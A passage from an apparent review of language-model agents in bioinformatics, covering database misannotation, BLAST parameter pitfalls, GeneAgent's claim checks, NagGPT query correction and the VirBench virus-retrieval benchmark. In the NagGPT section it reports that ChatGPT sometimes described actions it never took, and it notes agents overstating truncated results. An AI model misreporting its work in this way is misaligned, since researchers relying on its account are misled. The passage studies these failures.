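An agent can call the right tool, report the result faithfully and still give a false answer, because the database record may be wrong. Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of known proteins. For most of the rest, software finds a similar protein and copies its label. If that label is wrong, or if the two proteins do different things, the new record is wrong, and software can copy the error into later records.

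*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how common such errors are. The researchers examined 7,255 database sequences labelled as members of 37 enzyme families that laboratories had studied in detail. They counted a sequence as mislabelled unless it matched the general patterns of its wider group, matched the specific family, contained the amino acids needed for the reaction, and scored above a threshold for that family.

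The 37 families belong to six wider groups. In three large databases that relied mostly on automatic labels, including NCBI's general protein collection, average error rates ranged from about 5% in the best group to over 60% in the worst. Swiss-Prot's error rates were close to zero for most families. The researchers also found that mislabeling in NCBI's collection rose from almost none of the sequences added in 1993 to about 40% of those added in 2005.

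The checks seem reliable. Laboratories later tested 27 of the sequences, and the researchers had classified 26 correctly. But the researchers chose groups in which similar enzymes catalyse different reactions, which makes labelling unusually hard, so these rates do not apply to databases as a whole.

About 85% of the errors in NCBI's collection were labels more specific than the evidence supported. For example, one sequence was labeled "mandelate racemase", but it matched a different family, fuconate dehydratase, and had the amino acids for that reaction. Eleven other sequences matched it with E-values of 10^−150 or better and had the same wrong label. A model that ran BLAST on one of these proteins would find a dozen excellent matches, all with that label. The E-values would correctly show that the sequences are related, but they would not show that the label is true.

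These errors also last. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the mislabelled sequences, only three labels had been corrected. NCBI's collection is partly an archive, so the labels belong to the people who submitted them.

More recent laboratory work found an even higher rate among enzymes listed as S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases in BRENDA, a large enzyme database. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) selected 122 of the 1,058 sequences in this class, produced 65 as soluble proteins, and tested those for the expected activity. From these tests and the domains in the other sequences, they inferred that at least 78% of the class was mislabelled. Some of the inactive proteins may have folded incorrectly, but most of the class lacks the domain found in every confirmed member. Across all enzyme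 classes in BRENDA, nearly 18% of sequences resembled no tested member of their class.

PFUA and Zhuang and colleagues' system both search Swiss-Prot, which avoids most of these errors but covers far fewer proteins. In 2021, experts had reviewed only about 0.3% of UniProt's roughly 185 million automatically collected entries. Copying the label of the nearest Swiss-Prot entry can also create a new error if the two proteins catalyse different reactions.

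A careful agent could report the evidence behind a database annotation. In PFUA's channel example, tags in the Swiss-Prot record show that its description came from a rule for the protein family and that software assigned both of its Gene Ontology terms. The agent states the function as fact and omits the tags. The label is probably right, but the reader cannot tell whether it is an inference or a laboratory result. Schnoes and colleagues recommend recording the type of evidence and naming only the wider group when the evidence doesn't support anything more specific, and an agent could do both.

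As with GeneTuring, these tests cannot detect such errors, because their reference answers come from the same sort of database records.

### The best match may be missing

A search can also leave out the most useful match. NCBI's manual describes BLAST's max_target_seqs setting as the "Number of aligned sequences to keep". Many users assumed that BLAST ranks all the matches before cutting the list to this length, so that a value of 1 gives the best match. Shah, Nute and colleagues reported in *Misunderstood parameter of NCBI BLAST impacts the correctness of bioinformatics workflows* that this assumption is wrong. They write that BLAST "simply returns the first good hit found in the database" (quoted in *BLAST max alignment limits repartee two*, 2018).

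According to that blog post, the alarm over this claim is unwarranted, but *BLAST-QC* (Torkian, Hann and colleagues, 2020) reports that BLAST applies the limit before the final alignment with gaps, so it can discard a sequence that would have ranked first. NCBI replied that users had misunderstood the setting, but it also found a bug dating from 2012 and fixed it in 2018. The fix corrected nine of Shah and colleagues' ten test cases. BLAST now displays a warning when the limit is set below 5.

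Larger limits can cause trouble too. *BLAST max-target-seqs meets metabarcoding* (2024) describes a search with a region of DNA from *Phytophthora*, a group of microbes that cause plant diseases. Many database records lack the region's first 32 letters. With the website's default limit of 100, the best match shared 223 of 225 letters with the query, which suggested an unpublished variant. Raising the limit to 250 revealed shorter, 100% identical matches that BLAST had dropped in favour of longer, imperfect ones.

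The BLAST tool in ToolUniverse keeps 50 matches by default, and GeneGPT's demonstration sets the limit at five. If NCBI's server applies these limits in the same way, an agent could report that no identical sequence exists when one does. Short lists save space in the model's input, but it is safer to let BLAST keep several hundred matches and then sort and shorten the list with ordinary code, as Torkian and colleagues' program does.

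### Looking at the structure

A protein's three-dimensional structure can help decide between functions that a sequence search can't distinguish. Rembeza and Engqvist used the known structure of a spinach enzyme to mark seven amino acids that take part in its reaction, then checked whether their test proteins had them. Of the 14 active proteins with the usual domain, 12 had all seven, while 8 of the 10 inactive ones lacked at least one. But related enzymes with other functions have the same seven amino acids. Overlaying their structures showed other differences, such as an extra domain or a longer loop.

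PyMOL, ChimeraX and Mol* are widely used programs for viewing structures. They accept commands or code, so a language model can operate them much as it operates BLAST. The model would write instructions to load a structure, colour certain amino acids, lay one protein over another or measure a distance. The viewer reads the atoms' coordinates from a file and does the geometric calculations.

The model still has to choose the right structure and the right amino acids, and mistakes here can easily go unnoticed. Structure files do not always number amino acids the way sequence databases do. If a model uses a number from a UniProt record unchanged, the viewer may highlight the wrong amino acid, and the picture will look just as convincing as a correct one. A picture also depends on the data behind it. In VirBench, a later test, the images of virus proteins changed with the retrieved sequences.

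Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues had a model operate a viewer, so neither group measured how often a model hallucinates when it delegates to one. All four of PFUA's tools work from the sequence, and none opens a structure file. PFUA's smallest gain over BioMedGPT-R1, 25%, was on PDB-QA, the only one of the four benchmarks that is based on structure entries. A structure tool might help there, but nobody has tested one with PFUA.

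## GeneAgent and query correction: checking the model against databases

PFUA calls its tools before it answers. A model can also answer from memory first, and software can then look for evidence in databases. This order suits questions that no single record answers, such as what a group of genes has in common when an experiment shows their activity rising or falling together.

The usual method is enrichment analysis, which compares the list with thousands of named groups of genes and identifies those that overlap with it more than expected by chance. This method helps less when a list matches no known group well. A language model can suggest a name for any list. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4's suggestion was similar to the expert-assigned name for 73% of gene sets from the Gene Ontology. But a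 model can also suggest a function that the genes do not have.

### One gene set, step by step

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, describe an agent built at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), NCBI's parent organisation, to catch such inventions. It runs on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and can query 18 databases through four APIs. An earlier version of the paper, *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), includes a set of six genes: AKT1, CTNNB1, EGF, EGFR, NF2 and PTEN. The expected name was negative regulation of EGFR, a receptor that tells cells to grow. GeneAgent works through such a set as follows:

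1. GPT-4 writes a name for the set and a few paragraphs about the genes, using Hu and colleagues' prompt. Here the name was "EGFR Signaling Pathway Regulation", which is close to the expected one.
2. GPT-4 turns the name into claims, such as that these six genes regulate the EGFR pathway. It queries databases with the gene symbols, and they return the few known groups that fit the genes best. In this case, the results included endometrial, prostate and breast cancer.
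3. GPT-4 compares each claim with the results and labels it supported, partially supported or refuted. It rejected the EGFR claim because the results did not directly support it.
4. GPT-4 revises the name and paragraphs, splits the new paragraphs into claims about individual genes, and checks those too. This also gives the name a second check.
5. GPT-4 writes the final version from the second set of verdicts.

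The final name was "Cell Proliferation and Adhesion Regulation". Its similarity to the expected name was 0.470, compared with 0.739 for the original, on a scale where 1 means the same. The check had replaced a good answer with a vague one, and Wang and colleagues list this case among GeneAgent's failures.

### Results on 1,106 gene sets

GeneAgent usually did better than this. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,106 gene sets of 3 to 456 genes each and compared it with the same GPT-4 model, given the same prompt but without the checks. The sets came from the Gene Ontology, from NeST (a map of proteins that work together in cancer) and from MSigDB, another collection of named gene sets.

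| Measure | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, 1,000 Gene Ontology sets | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Average similarity, 50 NeST sets | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| Average similarity, 56 MSigDB sets | 0.722 | 0.736 |
| Names with similarity above 0.9 | 104 | 170 |
| Names with similarity above 0.7 | 545 | 614 |
| Names with similarity of exactly 1 | 3 | 15 |

The average scores rose only slightly, but GeneAgent produced many more names that were nearly identical to the expected ones. For a set named "protein nuclear transport", GPT-4 alone suggested "Telomere maintenance and nuclear transport", while GeneAgent suggested "Nucleocytoplasmic transport", which leaves out the unrelated reference to telomeres. The scores also varied more in the Gene Ontology and MSigDB sets, as would happen if the revisions improved some names and made others worse.

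Of the 402 Gene Ontology sets whose names scored between 0.7 and 0.9, 303 had names closer to a broader term than to the expected one. A broad name is less likely to be false, but it gives the researcher less information.

Wang and colleagues did not test GeneAgent with any other model. A current model would probably write better first drafts, so the checks would have fewer errors to correct.

### When the databases contain the test answers

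A name can differ from the expected one and still be true, so similarity to the expected name does not measure hallucination. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring it with the 56 MSigDB sets. They gave GPT-4 the reports from GeneAgent's checks, asked it to list functions for each set, and counted how many were also significant in g:Profiler, a standard enrichment program. With the reports, 80.7% of the functions matched (296 of 367), compared with 56.0% (195 of 348) when GPT-4 had no descriptions of the genes. Wang and colleagues suggest that functions without a match may be hallucinations.

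But GeneAgent itself queries g:Profiler for these sets and can include up to five of the tool's top results in a report. GPT-4 could therefore copy some of the expected answers from its prompt, which probably explains part of the gain.

The researchers were more careful in the main test, where they blocked g:Profiler for the Gene Ontology sets, because it could return the exact expected names, and blocked the matching part of MSigDB for the MSigDB sets. Some overlap may remain, because GeneAgent also uses NCBI's gene records, which list Gene Ontology terms for individual genes. In ordinary use nothing is blocked, so GeneAgent might do better on known sets than it did in the test, but a researcher could run g:Profiler on those sets without a language model.

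The same problem affects the test on new data. Wang and colleagues gave GeneAgent seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells. Two experts, who did not know which system wrote each answer, preferred GeneAgent to GPT-4 on six sets and found neither answer acceptable on the seventh. But the expected names came from an enrichment analysis with KEGG, a database of biological pathways that GeneAgent can query. Wang and colleagues describe blocking databases only for the Gene Ontology and MSigDB sets. Two of GeneAgent's names, "Rap1 signaling pathway" and "Bacterial invasion of epithelial cells", match the KEGG names word for word. As with PFUA, matching existing records is weak evidence that the agent can identify functions nobody has recorded.

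### What the 92% measures

According to NIH, 92% of GeneAgent's verification decisions were correct. Two reviewers examined 132 decisions from ten randomly chosen NeST gene sets and judged 122 correct. The other ten were wrong or only partly right, an average of one per gene set. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 96%, but decisions about the same gene set are probably related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

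The sample also differs from the other claims in its mix of verdicts. GeneAgent refuted 21% of the claims in the sample, compared with 8% across all 1,106 sets, and partially supported 11%, compared with 1%. The published figures don't show whether supporting or refuting verdicts were wrong more often, so the 92% can't be adjusted for this difference.

The reviewers judged whether each verdict fitted the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, not whether the claim was true. They could therefore count rejecting a true claim as correct if the databases had returned nothing relevant. Wang and colleagues' 2024 version credits the reviewing to two of its own authors, one of whom had helped build the system.

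### When a claim is missing from the database

Databases of gene function list what genes do, but rarely what they don't do. When a search doesn't support a claim, it has usually found no evidence either way, and GeneAgent has no separate verdict for this case.

One of the MSigDB sets contains genes that respond to androgens, the male sex hormones. GPT-4 first named it "Prostate Cancer Progression", and the first check supported this. In the second check, GeneAgent could not fully verify that KLK2 and KLK3 are well-known markers of prostate cancer. The claim is true, and KLK3 is the gene for PSA, the protein measured by the common prostate cancer blood test. GeneAgent still replaced the name with "Cytoplasmic Protein Interaction and Regulation", and the similarity score fell from 0.615 to 0.384. The new name may partly reflect the top database result, "cytoplasm".

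GeneAgent checked 15,848 claims. It supported 84% and gave no clear verdict on 7%. Wang and colleagues count claims without a clear verdict as unsupported, along with those GeneAgent refuted or only partially supported. The unsupported claims occurred in 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its answer for 703 of them. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the claims were false.

GeneAgent's check cannot distinguish a correct new idea from an invented one, because neither is in the databases. This limitation matters most for little-studied genes, where researchers have the most to gain from new ideas. GeneAgent could mark claims it cannot find in the databases as unconfirmed and leave them in the answer, so the researcher can decide whether to test them.

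### When the same model judges the evidence

Wang and colleagues argue that a model checking its own answers from memory tends to be overconfident, and that external databases reduce this problem. The databases provide independent evidence, but GPT-4 still writes the claims, reads the results and decides the verdicts.

In another of their failures, the set contained three genes, DDC, TH and SCN2B, and the expected name was "response to pyrethroid", a type of insecticide. GPT-4 named the set "Catecholamine Biosynthesis". The databases linked DDC and TH to related pathways, but not SCN2B. GPT-4 included this in its report but still marked the claim about all three genes as supported. Ordinary code could have counted two matches out of three and marked the claim as partially supported.

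GeneAgent also looked up most claims only once. It made 19,273 database calls for the 15,848 claims, so if each claim had at least one call, as Wang and colleagues report, at least 78% had exactly one. A verdict could therefore depend on a single unsuitable database, which the 2025 paper lists as one cause of false support.

### Correcting a query before it runs

Cinquin (2024), in *Steering veridical large language model analyses by correcting and enriching generated database queries*, puts the check earlier. Cinquin found that ChatGPT, used as a bioinformatics assistant, retrieved data poorly, invented data and made mistakes when manipulating sequences. To address these problems, Cinquin proposes NagGPT, a program that sits between the model and the databases.

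ChatGPT sends each query to NagGPT, which has special procedures for incorrect queries and passes queries on to the database. If the reply is large, NagGPT saves it to a file and gives ChatGPT a short extract, with comments to guide its next step. A companion version of ChatGPT, called Genomics Fetcher-Analyzer, then writes and runs Python code to analyse the data. It can draw on about a dozen databases, including those of NCBI, Ensembl and UniProt.

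Saving the reply to a file keeps long output from distracting the model, and Python can read a sequence from the file so that the model doesn't have to copy it. However, the model may treat the extract it receives as the complete result.

Cinquin describes the fixes as "partial mitigations". The remaining difficulties include code that harms the analysis, invented data, and confusion between the identifiers of different databases. The human gene for p53, for example, is 7157 in NCBI's gene database and ENSG00000141510 in Ensembl. ChatGPT also sometimes reported actions it had not taken. A program that handles the queries could detect a database search that never happened, but not an invented step in the later analysis.

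### Which errors each check can catch

The two designs cover different parts of the six-step tool call:

| Step | Correcting queries, as in NagGPT | Checking claims, as in GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to call a tool | No help if the model never writes a query | Checks the answer even if it came from memory |
| Choose the tool | May catch an identifier from another database | The check may itself use an unsuitable database |
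| Fill in the arguments | Can repair invalid values, but not valid ones that do not fit the question | May expose the resulting false answer |
| Execute the call | Can rescue a query that would have failed | No direct effect |
| Read the output | Helps with extracts and comments | May expose a misreading |
| Report the answer | No check | Checks the draft, but not the final rewrite |

Correcting queries works best on errors that a database would reject, such as "goat" in place of capra_hircus in BioTool. It works much less well on errors the database would accept, such as a missing species, because a program given only the query cannot determine which species the user meant. The program could add a comment that the results cover several species, which would give the model a chance to detect the omission.

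Checking the answer afterwards could catch this error, but only if the check takes the species from the user's question rather than from the model's earlier query. If the check also leaves out the species, it will retrieve the same wrong record and support the false answer.

The two designs could work together, since GeneAgent's checks are also tool calls and could pass through a program like NagGPT. Neither would detect wrong database labels like those Schnoes and colleagues found, and GeneAgent might replace a correct answer with an incorrect one from the database.

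### How the press described GeneAgent

NIH (2025) claims in its press release that GeneAgent mitigates hallucination and notes that such systems are still limited by the information they can use. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, wrote that, according to NIH, the tool "does not carry the risk of hallucinations". NIH did not claim this in its release, and the paper's results contradict it. By Wang and colleagues' measure, 19.3% of the functions listed with the help of GeneAgent's reports had no match in g:Profiler, and GeneAgent accepted a name that did not fit all the genes in the pyrethroid set.

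Hansen's article also presents the 92% as a result of the test on more than 1,100 gene sets, but the reviewers examined only ten. NIH describes that sample correctly. It also calls the figure high, "especially when compared to GPT-4", but the reviewers assessed only GeneAgent's decisions. UC Irvine's notice about Cinquin's work, *New paper from Olivier Cinquin on AI and bioinformatics*, is more restrained. It introduces the paper as a study of "pitfalls and possibilities" and reprints the abstract, including the phrase "partial mitigations".

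## VirBench: retrieving virus sequences with and without a dedicated tool

GeneAgent checks an answer one claim at a time, which helps only if the answer contains a false claim. Many virology projects begin with a request for every sequence of a certain virus that meets certain conditions. If an agent returns 106 genuine records when 266 in the database meet the conditions, each of the 106 will pass a check, even though the answer is missing 160 records.

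VirBench, a benchmark from June 2026, tests requests of this kind with 120 queries about 40 pathogens. For each query, researchers counted the matching sequences by hand on NCBI Virus, NCBI's portal for virus sequences. Ferdous Nasri, a doctoral researcher, started and coordinated the project, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Nasri Ferdous solves a globally known problem in bioinformatics*.

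*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), by a member of the team, argues that agents need "deterministic" tools for fetching data. Retrieval is deterministic if the same query on the same data always returns the same complete set of records. Completeness matters because a program that always stopped after the first page of results would give consistent but usually wrong results. The team built such a tool, gget virus, and tested every agent with and without it.

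### Six agents that could already reach the data

Four of the agents were general models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5.5. They could search the web and write and run Python code, with up to 25 turns per question and two minutes for each piece of code. The code could contact NCBI and download Python packages. The other two, Edison Analysis and Biomni, are built for scientific research and used their own tools. Biomni ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

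Therefore, no agent had to answer from memory, as GPT-4o did in part of GeneTuring. VirBench compares improvised database access with access through a purpose-built tool, so its results do not measure how often a model without a database would invent an answer.

Each agent ran every query three times and had to give a single number, the count of matching sequences. Accuracy is the share of runs in which that number was exactly right. The researchers also measured how much the three counts varied:

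stability = 1 / (1 + σ / μ)

Here μ is the mean of the three counts and σ is their standard deviation. Three identical counts give a stability of 1. On one Ebola query, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences. The mean is 42 and the standard deviation is about 45, so the stability is about 0.48. An agent that returned 106 sequences every time would have a stability of 1, even though 106 is the wrong count.

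A correct count does not guarantee the correct set of records either. An agent that wrongly drops ten sequences and wrongly keeps ten others gets full marks. Such coincidences should be rare when thousands of records match, but they are more likely when only a few do.

### Accuracy with and without gget virus

| | Without gget virus | With gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate agent | 16.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 90.0% |
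| Most accurate agent | 91.3% (GPT-5.5) | 99.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Gap between them | 74.4 points | 9.7 points |

With gget virus, stability was between 0.92 and 1.00 for every agent, and most agents needed less time and fewer tool calls. The least accurate agent with the tool did almost as well as the most accurate one without it. A laboratory that cannot afford the newest model could therefore get similar results by using the tool with a cheaper one.

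Even an accuracy of 91.3% is low for a project that needs many datasets. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of ten retrievals right is about 40% at that accuracy and about 97% at an accuracy of 99.7%.

These figures exclude runs that gave no readable number. The researchers also repeated or excluded runs that ended in an explicit error, such as a timeout. For GPT-5.5, that left 344 of 360 runs without the tool and 352 with it. If every excluded run counted as wrong, its accuracy would be about 87% without the tool and 97.5% with it, a slightly larger gain.

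In the runs with gget virus, the prompt told the agent to use the tool and included a manual adapted for agents. In the other runs, the agent had to find NCBI's documentation itself. Some of the gain may therefore come from the manual rather than the software, and a run with an equally clear guide to NCBI's own APIs would have shown how much.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the team free use of their models, one of the co-authors works at Anthropic, and Anthropic published Luebbert's essay. These ties don't seem to have biased the results towards Anthropic, since Claude Sonnet 4 came last. A more relevant concern is that the team that wrote the queries also wrote gget virus, which is meant to reproduce the filters on the website that supplied the answers. The team keeps the full set of queries private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, which means other researchers have to ask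 for access to check the counts.

### How a retrieval goes wrong

The main difficulty is that the NCBI Virus website offers filters that NCBI's APIs lack. The Datasets API, the usual route for a program, can filter by host and by place, but not by collection date, sequence length or protein. An agent that uses it has to download a larger set of records and write code to do the rest of the filtering. The team worked through three examples, and the table gives the number of records from each source:

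| Query | NCBI Virus website | Datasets API, with the filters it supports | gget virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2 sequences released in 2025 that include the surface glycoprotein | 115,987 | 171,371 | 115,987 |
| Virus sequences from people in Switzerland, released before 2000 | 47 | About 186,000 (an estimate, because the request failed) | 47 |
| HIV-1 sequences integrated into human DNA, with a certain protein and a minimum length | 274 | 1,333,382 | 309 |

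The API returns up to 1,000 records per page, so the SARS-CoV-2 query takes 172 pages. An agent that stops after the first page gets only 1,000 records, while one that fetches all 172 but doesn't apply the remaining filters gets 48% too many.

VirBench's agents returned too few records when they stopped partway through a large download, and too many when they misapplied a filter. The counts were furthest off for influenza A, HIV-1 and SARS-CoV-2, which have the most records. The two-minute limit on each piece of code may have contributed, since a long download could exceed it.

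Agents also struggled when records stored information in unexpected places. For example, the location where a sample was collected may be in a field the agent doesn't read. A record can also list the country of the laboratory that submitted the sequence, which is often not where the patient lived.

Accuracy declined as queries became more complex, especially beyond three or four filters. Compounding errors would produce this pattern. An agent that applies each filter correctly 95% of the time would get every filter right in about 90% of runs with two filters and about 70% of runs with seven.

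Luebbert attributes most of the variation to the databases and their interfaces. In a test that partly supports this, the team ran all 120 queries every hour for a day using ordinary programs instead of a language model. gget virus returned the right count in all 2,880 runs, compared with 2,543 (88%) for a simple script built on the Datasets API and 2,598 (90%) for one built on NCBI's command-line program. Specialists wrote both scripts, which failed partly because NCBI's servers do not always respond properly. GPT-5.5's score of 91.3% is similar, but the comparison is rough because the agents' scores leave out runs that ended in an error.

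But GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74 points apart using the same databases and the same two tools. The interface makes the task hard, but a stronger model does much better with it.

### Incomplete is different from invented

When an agent stops a download early, the records it has are real, but its claim that there are no others is false. A confident wrong count is still a hallucination in the sense used here, but it needs a different remedy from an invented gene identifier. Comparing the number of records downloaded with the database's total for the query is a better check than asking the agent to cite its sources. Citations would not help, because the agent would cite 106 genuine accession numbers.

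VirBench does not show how many of the wrong counts had no source. An agent that gave up after 25 turns and guessed would score zero, as would one that downloaded half the records. However, the Claude and GPT models were prompted to describe their methods after giving the number, so those descriptions might help distinguish some of the guesses from the partial downloads.

The website's count can also be incomplete. In the HIV-1 example above, gget virus found 35 more records than the website because the website's protein filter requires an exact match, so it misses names that are capitalized differently. Under VirBench's rules, the more complete answer to such a query would count as an error. gget virus matched every reference count in the day-long test, so probably either the 120 queries avoid this problem or the researchers corrected the counts.

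Even a person using the website needs to know how it handles dates. It shifts the start date one day earlier and excludes the end date, so the team entered 2 January 2025 and 1 January 2026 to get everything released in 2025.

### How gget virus works

gget virus is part of gget, an existing free package for querying genome databases. An agent or a person writes one command with the name of the virus and the filters, and the program does the rest in a fixed order:

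1. It asks NCBI for short descriptions of the records, without the sequences, and applies every filter that NCBI's server supports. It goes through all the pages of results.
2. It applies most of the remaining filters, such as collection date and length, to these descriptions on the user's own computer.
3. If a filter depends on details such as which proteins a sequence contains, the program fetches the full GenBank records for the sequences still on the list and checks them.
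4. It downloads the sequences that have passed so far and applies any filter that needs the sequence itself, such as a limit on unknown letters.
5. It saves the sequences, their descriptions and a summary of the run.

gget virus downloads much less data because it fetches the sequences late in the process. For the SARS-CoV-2 query, it downloads 3.8 GB, while NCBI's command-line program would download 284 GB, most of which the user would then delete. gget virus also retries failed requests, and if NCBI's server rejects a filter, it removes that filter from the request and applies it locally. For SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A, it starts from NCBI's ready-made packages for these viruses.

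The summary records the exact command, the software version and the number of records left after each stage, so it is much easier to audit than code that an agent writes for one question and then discards. A reader who doubts the count can see which filters the agent used, and another laboratory can run the same command.

### Errors that remained with the tool

The model still has to turn the question into arguments and report the output correctly, and most of the remaining errors arose in these steps. Some agents filtered valid output a second time and lost correct records. Others read only part of a file, passed wrong arguments, or ignored the instruction to use gget virus and wrote their own code.

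A valid argument to *gget virus* can easily mean something unintended. According to scverse's manual, if a user lists two proteins, the program keeps every sequence that has at least one of them. An agent that lists two proteins because it wants sequences with both will get too many sequences and no error message. BioTool's calls can contain the same kind of silent error.

gget virus also cannot return records that NCBI fails to deliver. In one of the manual's examples, a search for Ebola virus finds 2,150 records, but the program cannot fetch the GenBank details for 20 of them and leaves those out. The run ends with 2,130 sequences and the status "Command completed with warnings". The same command on another day might return all 2,150, so retrieval is deterministic only as long as NCBI's servers work. The summary does report the shortfall, along with addresses for trying the failed requests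 again, but an agent that only counts the sequences in the output file will miss it.

In another example, NCBI's server fails during a search for virus sequences from people in Gabon. The summary includes the command's failure, but further down it lists the number of final sequences as 0. An agent that reads only that count could report that no such sequences exist. Singh and colleagues found that agents often fail to mention that a result may be cut short. They use the term "silent amplification" for turning a partial result into a stronger claim, such as when an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent describes them as "the records".

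gget virus also does not correct errors in the records. If a laboratory entered the wrong country or date, the tool will filter on the wrong value every time.

### One Ebola query and the conclusions drawn from it

The Ebola query with counts of 106, 15 and 5 shows how a missing record can affect later work. It searches for Zaire ebolavirus sequences from people in Africa, collected between 1 January and 20 June 2014, early in the West African epidemic. Each sequence must have at least 15,200 letters (about 80% of the genome), with no more than 1,900 unknown, and must not come from virus grown in a laboratory. The website returns 266 records.

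The Datasets API supports only two of these seven filters, host and place, so Claude Sonnet 4 had to write code for the other five. Its three runs, all with the same prompt, found 40%, 6% and 2% as many sequences as expected.

The team then used each set to estimate when the outbreak began. Viruses pick up mutations at a fairly steady rate, so a program can compare samples with known dates, estimate the rate, and work back to the most recent common ancestor of all the samples. These are the dates it gave:

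| Set of sequences | Number of records | Estimated date of the common ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by hand from the website | 266 | January 2014, in line with earlier studies |
| Claude Sonnet 4, first run | 106 | April 2014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two smaller sets | 15 or 5 | 1922 |

The first run had no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic started. Leaving out a branch of a family tree can only make the common ancestor of the rest more recent or leave it unchanged, so one would expect a later date. The date of 1922 must have another explanation. The set used for that date probably had too few sequences to estimate the mutation rate reliably, or it included some that did not belong.

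Any virologist would reject a date of 1922, but April 2014 is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. It would suggest that the virus had been spreading for about three months less than it really had, which could lead an investigator to stop looking for earlier cases or to look in the wrong country.

The team also mapped known mutations onto the three-dimensional structure of the Ebola glycoprotein, the protein on the surface of the virus, and marked the areas where two antibody treatments, maftivimab and MBP134, attach. Many mutations in those areas would suggest that the virus might escape the treatment. With sequences from Claude Sonnet 4's first attempt, the picture was close to the one based on manual retrieval. With the second set, most of the mutated positions were missing, so the target areas looked more stable than they are. With the third set, different positions were highlighted.

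People made these pictures, which all show the same structure and differ only in colour, which depends on the sequences. A structure viewer draws whatever data it receives, so using a reliable program to make the picture does not correct an incomplete retrieval. Luebbert offers these analyses only as illustrations, and they come from the weakest model tested. GPT-5.5 would make such errors much less often.

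The example was timely when the essay appeared. In May 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Zaire ebolavirus. By the end of the month, the World Health Organization had reported more than 1,000 confirmed and suspected cases. Researchers had to compare the new genomes with older ones to judge whether existing tests and treatments would still work, and that comparison starts with the same kind of sequence retrieval.

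### Will better models make such tools unnecessary?

Luebbert thinks that if models keep improving at the rate seen in VirBench, it is "easy to imagine" that agents will soon learn to handle messy portals on their own, and that the benefit of tools like gget virus will approach zero. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 91.3% about a year later. Developers have since released stronger models, which may have closed some of the remaining gap.

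Nasri is firmer in the Hasso Plattner Institute's profile: "We cannot simply prompt our way out of this data bottleneck." That is true of the missing API filters, which no prompt can add. But GPT-5.5 worked around most of the problem by writing better code, so the bottleneck limits a strong model less than the remark suggests.

Better models might also choose dedicated tools without being told to. In one run where GPT-5.5 wasn't given gget virus, it found and used the tool on its own. Of its three attempts at that query, only this one gave the correct answer. An agent that recognizes and uses an existing solution is more useful than one that solves the problem again from scratch, but someone still has to build the tool.

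Luebbert gives several reasons to keep a dedicated tool even if agents can manage without one. An agent that works out the retrieval anew each time may be too slow and expensive for routine work. Its code may also differ from run to run, which makes it hard to audit and trust. Even if two agents both get 99% right, a laboratory has reason to prefer the one whose method is a single command that a colleague can read and repeat.

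Models also have difficulty with databases other than NCBI Virus. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) includes 86 questions about specific entries in biological databases, drawing on a list of 43 data sources. These questions were among the hardest in the benchmark, even for models with web search and code execution. A tool like gget virus covers only one of those sources, so somebody would have to build and maintain many more tools.

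Packaging a tool for agents has become easier. *AI for Biologists*, a review from November 2026, compares the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, to USB because a developer prepares a database or program once and any compatible agent can then use it. The review also describes Paper2Agent, which turns the code behind a research paper into such tools. Its tools for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, did better than general agents. This is a single case, but it suggests that packaging still matters.

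A badly made tool, however, can be worse than none because it can omit data that the database provides. Singh and colleagues confirmed failures in two thirds of their test cases for BV-BRC, a database of bacteria and viruses, though they had picked cases where they expected problems. The ToolUniverse tool for BV-BRC returns the database's internal genome numbers but drops the accession numbers that NCBI uses, so an agent cannot easily find the same genome at NCBI. An agent that queried BV-BRC directly would have received both.

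gget virus avoids this problem for now, partly because its developers worked with NCBI staff and run automatic tests twice a week. It will need repairs whenever NCBI changes its interfaces. A more lasting solution would be for NCBI to offer the website's filters in its API. An agent could then get the 266 Ebola records with an ordinary request, and much of gget virus would no longer be needed, whatever model the agent ran on.

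## Statistics and analysis pipelines: BioAgent Bench and the Galaxy comparison

A request for virus sequences can specify every filter, so a program like gget virus only has to apply them. Many biology questions need a chain of programs that ends in a statistical test, with each program reading the previous one's output file. Users rarely specify every choice that such an analysis requires.

A common example is differential expression analysis, like the DESeq2 comparison of treated and untreated airway cells. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, and a sequencing machine reads fragments of that RNA. An agent has to discard poor-quality reads, match the rest to genes, count the reads for each gene, and pass the counts to DESeq2.

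### What DESeq2 computes and what the model chooses

DESeq2 starts from a table of counts with one row per gene and one column per sample. Love, Huber and Anders (2014), in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, give its model of a gene's count in a sample:

mean μ = s · q

variance = μ + α · μ²

Here s adjusts for the total number of reads from the sample, q is proportional to the amount of the gene's RNA, and α measures how much samples from the same condition differ. If μ is 100 and α is 0.1, the variance is 1,100, so counts typically vary by about 33 reads. Random sampling of reads alone would make them vary by about 10.

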